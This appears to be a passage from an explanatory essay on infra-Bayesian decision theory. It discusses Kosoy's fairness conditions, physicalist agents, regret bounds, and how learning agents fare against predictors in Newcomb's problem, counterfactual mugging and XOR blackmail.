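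Kosoy has leaned towards the view that agents should not be expected to succeed in games that fail the fairness condition. She argues that a learning agent holds several hypotheses about the world, and if it sees something that is impossible under one of them, not just unlikely, it must discard that hypothesis and act on the others. An agent that kept following the best policy for the discarded hypothesis would, in her words, be "too updateless".

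Suppose an agent facing a perfect predictor plans to take both boxes if it sees the million, and then sees it. A perfect predictor would have left the box empty for such an agent, so the agent should conclude that it is in some other game, perhaps one in which the box is always full and taking both boxes gains it $1,000. Evidential decision theory also has trouble here because, as *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* notes, it is ill-posed when it has to condition on an event with zero probability.

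Kosoy would therefore count a problem as fair only if it satisfies pseudocausality. Nobody thinks an agent irrational for losing a game that rewards choosing alphabetically, and she would excuse failure in perfect transparent Newcomb on similar grounds. She accepts some loss of reflective consistency, the agreement between what an agent does and what it would have wanted itself to do, because without pseudocausality the theory no longer guarantees that the agent can learn.

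This stems from an older disagreement about method. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy objected that decision theorists treat learning a model of the world and using it to make choices as separate problems. She has since added that a real agent is never certain which decision problem it faces, so if it observes something that has zero probability in one problem, it should conclude that it faces a different one.

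The updateless reply is that a full box is impossible only for an agent that would take both. An agent that would leave the $1,000 expects to see the million, so seeing it gives the agent no reason to reject the hypothesis that the predictor is perfect. Suppose that before the game the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the predictor being perfect and 0.01 to the box always being full. Planning to one-box on a full box is worth $1,000,000 under either hypothesis. Planning to two-box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A two-boxer will find a full box only 1% of the time, although when it does, it will be sure it chose well.

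The loss of reflective consistency can also be measured in dollars. Suppose the agent can buy a device, before the predictor looks, that stops it from taking both boxes if the large one is full. Any predictor that knows about the device fills the large box, so the agent can be sure of $1,000,000 less the price. In the translated game without the device, it can be sure of only $1,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $999,000 for the device, although it could have acted the same way without paying.

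Kosoy has stated a result that rules this out in games that meet a form of pseudocausality. In those games, an agent using the limiting rule with the large constant always has a best policy that involves no binding. This is a good argument for the condition as a description of where the theory works, but it doesn't show that an agent outside those games has done well by taking $1,000.

Functional decision theory recommends the best policy in perfect transparent Newcomb, as it does in all the other examples in *Formalizing Newcombian problems*. According to that paper, the infra-Bayesian theory has the advantage that a learning agent could run it as code. Kosoy argues that nobody has precisely defined functional decision theory's counterfactuals. Defenders of functional decision theory have the better claim about which policy earns more, but they have not yet explained how an agent that starts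 out ignorant would learn to follow it.

One commenter told Kosoy that learning agents ought to learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy replied that there is probably a literal impossibility theorem. She gave no proof or exact statement of it, so this is a conjecture.

Any such theorem would need a limited scope. An agent that played the perfect game many times could choose a complete policy before each round, stick to it and keep a score for each policy. "One-box only if full" would earn $1,000,000 every time, and the agent would come to prefer it without seeing anything it thought impossible. Kosoy thinks blind trial and error over whole policies misses the point, because a learning agent should exploit regularities in the world. A theorem would more plausibly apply to agents that revise their hypotheses step by step.

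### Agents that look for themselves in the world

Kosoy had cited infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory she developed with Appel, as a reason for her doubts. She then corrected herself, saying that pseudocausality is not quite the right fairness condition for a physicalist agent, and that such an agent would one-box in a straightforward version of repeated transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

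*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* is Filan's interview with Kosoy about how the theory works. In the usual picture, an agent stands outside its environment, sends it actions and receives observations. A physicalist agent's hypotheses instead describe the whole universe from a bird's-eye view, along with the outputs of computations. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running.

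The search uses counterfactuals to test whether the universe is running a program. The agent supposes that the program gives one output, then another, and compares the resulting universes. If they differ physically, the universe is running the program. In Kosoy's example, a hypothesis predicts whether the agent will see a red room. The agent takes its own program with a red room as input and asks whether the universe would look different if the program's output were to raise the left hand instead of the right. If so, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

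This test probably explains why the agent one-boxes. A perfect predictor has to determine what the agent's program would output if given a full box as input. That output determines whether the real box is full, so the universe differs depending on it. By the physicalist test, the universe is therefore running the agent's program on a full box, even if the real box is empty. The predictor's forecast and the agent's choice are then the output of the same program on the same input, so they can't disagree. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about simulations, but his argument requires them to be conscious and this one doesn't.

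Kosoy describes the formalism as updateless because the agent chooses its policy in advance. But she gives two games in which a physicalist agent may do worse than a fully updateless one.

In one game, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box both after pressing A and after pressing B. The agent may not randomise. The table shows the payoffs for an agent that presses A.

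| What it would do after pressing B | One-boxes after A | Two-boxes after A |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Worst case** | **$0** | **$1,000** |

An updateless agent plans to one-box after either button and gets $1,000,000. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard the agent that pressed B as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable. If it then assumes the worst about that agent's choice, it takes both boxes.

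The game also fails the ordinary fairness condition, because an agent that presses A can never show what it would have done after pressing B. The physicalist agent can handle the hidden mistake in transparent Newcomb, where the unseen situation is an observation the agent might have received, but it may not be able to handle this one. The unseen situation here includes an action that the agent's program would not produce, and Kosoy suggests that the policy is ill-defined in that situation.

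In her other game, the agent sees a green or a red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B, but the light is always red.

An updateless agent plans to one-box after green and two-box after red. Omega fills the box because of the plan for green. The light then comes up red, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent may two-box after either color. If it remembers seeing green, it decides that all its assumptions about the world need revising, including the assumption that one-boxing pays. If Omega foresees this, it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 after red.

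Kosoy's argument about impossible observations is strongest here, because no policy makes the light turn green. In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, an agent can make a full box appear by being the kind that would one-box on seeing it. Someone who had learned that green never appears, and then saw it, would have good reason to doubt everything else they had learned about the game.

The plan for green still costs the agent little. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that green can appear after all, in some other game where one-boxing would cost it $1,000. The plan then has an expected cost of $10 and an expected gain of $990,000, because it brings in the million in the other 99% of cases. The agent would therefore bind itself to the plan beforehand. Kosoy and the updateless theorists disagree about whether it can also follow the plan after abandoning the beliefs that justified it.

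Kosoy allows that there may be a fairness condition weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one updateless decision theory needs. For physicalist agents, it would have to admit perfect transparent Newcomb and exclude both games with buttons. She does not say exactly what it would be.

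## What learning agents do when the predictor errs

In nearly all the examples so far, the agent started with a correct description of its game. It knew the prizes, what the predictor was forecasting, and either the error rate or a range that contained it. A real agent would have to learn much of this by playing. Whether it can depends on its hypotheses and on whether the predictor foresees each individual choice or only knows how often the agent makes each choice.

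### Regret and learnability

Suppose an agent plays the opaque game many times and considers two hypotheses about the predictor's accuracy. If the accuracy is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 a round and two-boxing $101,000. If it is 0.4, one-boxing is worth $400,000 and two-boxing $601,000. The agent can one-box for a hundred rounds, count the full boxes, and then settle on the better act. If the accuracy turns out to be 0.4, the test costs $201,000 a round, but losing that amount for a hundred rounds matters little to a patient enough agent.

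Kosoy and Appel make this precise for belief functions. Write V(π, Θ, U) for the lowest value that Murphy can force on policy π under the belief function Θ. The regret of π is its shortfall from the best policy for that hypothesis:

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of V(π*, Θ, U) − V(π, Θ, U)

A collection of hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor γ, such that for every i

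R(π_γ, Θ_i, U_γ) → 0 as γ → 1

The agent doesn't know which hypothesis holds, so the same family has to work for all of them.

Some collections are not learnable because they contain traps. For example, a collection might contain one hypothesis under which an agent that two-boxes in the first round never wins anything again, and another under which the same happens to an agent that one-boxes. Whichever the agent chooses first, it loses all later winnings under one of the two hypotheses, however patient it is.

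Kosoy and Appel prove that if a collection is learnable, any family of policies that is optimal for a prior over the collection will learn it, provided the prior gives every hypothesis some weight. The agent therefore doesn't need a separate plan for experimenting. A policy's value under the prior is, up to rescaling, the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses, so the optimal policy has the lowest average regret. If some policy brings that average close to zero, the optimal one does too. Because regret is never negative, the regret on a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 is at most a hundred times the average, so it approaches zero as the average does.

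The theorem doesn't establish which collections are learnable, and the value of low regret depends on the hypothesis. If a hypothesis places no constraints on the predictor, the most an agent can guarantee is $1,000, so a two-boxer has no regret under that hypothesis, even if the real predictor is excellent. Low regret is more valuable in repeated games that meet the fairness condition, where a policy that is optimal for the translated game also becomes optimal for the original one.

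Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study which collections of models an agent can learn. Each model assigns every decision a convex set of distributions, and an adversary that may react to past play chooses from that set. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but they are close enough to determine exactly when an agent can learn at a power-law rate. They apply the theory to linear bandits (games of repeated choice with a linear reward structure) and to reinforcement learning with small tables of states, but do not address how much computation the agent would need. This work advances learning with sets of distributions, though neither application is a Newcomb problem.

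### An experiment with a known error rate

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues ran an infra-Bayesian agent on a small version of the opaque game. The clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent may randomise. It compares a finite list of policies, each of which one-boxes with some probability p, and draws its act from the best one. The predictor reads p but doesn't see the act. If its accuracy is α, between 0.5 and 1, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

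q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 1 it forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. At α = 0.5 it guesses.

A forecast of one-boxing adds 10 to the reward whatever the agent does, and two-boxing adds 1 whatever the forecast. The expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below 0.55. Neal's accuracy threshold is also 0.55 when the prizes are in a ratio of ten to one.

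| Accuracy α | Always one-box | One-box half the time | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |

Aryal and colleagues plot the measured rewards and one-boxing rates, averaged over 1,000 episodes, but don't list the numbers. They report that the agent consistently chose the optimal policy and earned the optimal reward. This implies a one-boxing rate of 0 and an average reward of about 11 − 10α when α is below 0.55, and a rate of 1 and an average reward of about 10α when α is above 0.55.

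The agent had little chance to go wrong, because it knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start and did not update on what it saw. The experiment therefore tested a known error rate, not a misprediction. No hypothesis included a policy that the agent could contradict, and with the accuracy fixed, Murphy had nothing to choose. An ordinary program that calculated the expected reward of each p would have behaved the same way. The experiment hardly tests the theory, but it does show that the code works, which is useful to know for a first implementation.

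Aryal and colleagues also claim that their agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", whereas an evidential agent one-boxes for a different reason and may go wrong in similar games. This experiment can't support that claim, since both agents make the same choice. XOR blackmail, where they choose differently, would have been a better test.

Their agent did learn from its results in two other experiments, but neither involved a predictor. One used ordinary levers, and the other used levers that could carry a trap.

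### Ordinary learners and what the predictor foresees

Kosoy claims that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm will come to one-box if it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Many such algorithms are value-based, meaning that they estimate the reward that follows each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. If the predictor foresees each act with 90% accuracy, the estimates approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The learner comes to favor one-boxing without modeling whether its choice causes the money to be there.

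An early experiment supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) recast Newcomb's problem as a choice about whether to make a repair, and tested unmodified learning algorithms on it, including SARSA, a standard one. The algorithms learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can drift towards two-boxing even when always one-boxing would earn more. In its version of the problem, the clear box is worth 5, the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing, and the predictor knows only the probability with which the agent one-boxes. If a learner one-boxes 95% of the time, the opaque box is full 95% of the time, whichever act the learner takes in a given round. One-boxing therefore earns 9.5 on average and two-boxing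 14.5. The learner discovers this by experimenting, and two-boxes more often. The opaque box is then full less often, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner drifts towards always two-boxing. That earns 5 a round, while always one-boxing would earn 10.

Bell and colleagues show that if a value-based learner keeps exploring, estimates its rewards accurately in the long run and comes to choose the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent is following it, no other act would have a higher expected reward than the acts the agent takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

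The two claims are about different predictors. Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the game is an ordinary decision process and the standard theory of reinforcement learning applies. They prefer their own version for AI systems because a program can act pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code still knows the probabilities of its actions.

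The difference lies in where the predictor's errors fall. Against the learner that one-boxes 95% of the time, the predictor's forecast matches the act in 90.5% of rounds, but it is right in 95% of the rounds in which the learner one-boxes and in only 5% of those in which it two-boxes. These two accuracies add up to 1 whatever the learner's probability of one-boxing. An evidential agent should one-box only if they add up to more than 1.001 with the usual prizes, or more than 1.5 with Bell and colleagues' prizes. The learner is therefore responding correctly to a predictor that can't tell when the learner is about to depart from its habits. It does ignore the fact that its habits determine how often the box is full, which may be a mistake.

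Aryal and colleagues' predictor also uses only probabilities. The table uses their prizes to show where a value-based learner that keeps exploring would end up, if it settles, when facing each kind of predictor.

| Accuracy α | Predictor foresees each act | Predictor reads only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | two-boxes, earns 6 | two-boxes, earns 6 |
| 0.6 | one-boxes, earns 6 | two-boxes, earns 5 |
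| 0.8 | one-boxes, earns 8 | two-boxes, earns 3 |
| 1 | one-boxes, earns 10 | two-boxes, earns 1 |

Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent the formula for the forecast, and it earned 8 at α = 0.8 against a predictor of the second kind. A value-based learner has to work from its rewards alone, so that score does not necessarily show that the infra-Bayesian agent is the better learner. Aryal and colleagues report no results for an ordinary learner on this game.

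A learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing even here. Bell and colleagues show that it only has to settle on a policy for which all the acts it actually takes do equally well, as is true of any policy that always takes the same act. Such a learner does well because it never finds out that two-boxing would have paid more.

The motivating example is a self-driving car. Each day, an experimenter randomly chooses whether the car drives carefully or aggressively, and the other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may do better in this experiment. But if the car always drives carefully and people know it, they may start cutting it off, which the experiment could not reveal.

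Sometimes a value-based learner never settles. In Death in Damascus, Death forecasts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, and it is also the only ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't settle on an even mixture, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also simulated a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad than meeting him in Damascus, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Learners that chose at random, with a bias towards the better estimate, reliably found this mixture as long as they reduced the randomness slowly. Value-based learning can therefore do well against a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities when the ratifiable policy is also the best one.

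At least in small games, a learner can use a simpler remedy than worst-case reasoning by keeping a score for each policy instead of each act. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They also mention systems that estimate reward as a function of the whole policy, but say it is not yet clear how practical these are. The obvious obstacle in a long game is the number of policies.

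### Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail

Kosoy concedes that reinforcement learning fails in counterfactual mugging and in repeated XOR blackmail. In the mugging, the learner chooses only after heads, when it loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. The $1,000,000 comes after tails, when the learner has no choice to make, so a learner that scores each round separately doesn't credit the prize to paying. It therefore learns to refuse and stops receiving the prize.

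In XOR blackmail, suppose the blackmailer correctly predicts how the learner will respond to each letter. If the learner pays, its house is sound and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, the house has termites and it loses $1,000,000. The learner therefore learns to pay, although a policy of refusing costs less on average. It still learns to pay when the blackmailer makes errors, as long as the error rate is below about 0.487. At an error rate of 0.1, for example, a letter is followed by an average loss of about $2,100 if the learner pays and $83,300 if it refuses.

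However, Kosoy's claim about blackmail needs the same qualification as the claim about one-boxing. If the blackmailer reads only the learner's probabilities, then whether there are termites when a letter arrives doesn't depend on whether the learner pays this time. Refusing always saves $1,000, so the learner comes to refuse. An ordinary learner behaves like an evidential agent when the predictor foresees its acts, and learns to one-box and to pay blackmailers. If the predictor knows only its probabilities, it behaves like a causal agent and learns to two-box and to refuse. It fails in counterfactual mugging with either kind of predictor.

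### Experiments still to be done

Apparently no one has published an experiment on transparent Newcomb with a predictor that sometimes errs. It would be more informative than the opaque game, because ordinary learners and infra-Bayesian agents should behave differently in it whatever kind of predictor they face. With prizes of $100 and $1, a learner that sees a full box gets $101 for taking both boxes and $100 for taking only that box. If it scores each round separately, it will learn to take both, and at an error rate of 0.01 it will earn about $2 a round. The infra-Bayesian agent should one-box when the box is full and earn about $99 a round. An experiment at that error rate would need thousands of rounds, because a finite Nirvana becomes accurate only on a time scale of 1/ε.

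*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a way to build such a predictor. The environment keeps a copy of the agent, trains it on the same history, and checks what it would do if that history had been different. For the transparent game, the environment would show the copy a full box, note how many boxes it takes, and reverse that prediction with probability ε. Aryal and colleagues' program would first need to be extended, because it handles only problems whose state doesn't change.

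A smaller change to the existing experiment would at least give Murphy a choice. Suppose the agent knew only that α lies between 0.5 and 1. Always one-boxing then guarantees an average of 5, and always two-boxing guarantees 1. One-boxing half the time earns an average of 5.5 at every accuracy, and no other policy guarantees as much, so a worst-case agent should do that. An agent that spread its belief evenly over the range would one-box every time and expect 7.5. If the agent also had to narrow the range using its results, the experiment would combine learning with a predictor.

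Experiments may be scarce partly because the field has had other priorities. *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, a blog post that describes itself as very tentative, complains that leading infra-Bayesian researchers preferred proving regret bounds to discussing how to implement an agent for such problems. This is one person's impression, but the published work is consistent with it. The guarantees for learning agents are theorems about agents that can find the optimal policy for their prior, and nobody has yet shown that a program can do this in a game where it must discover the predictor's mistakes through play.
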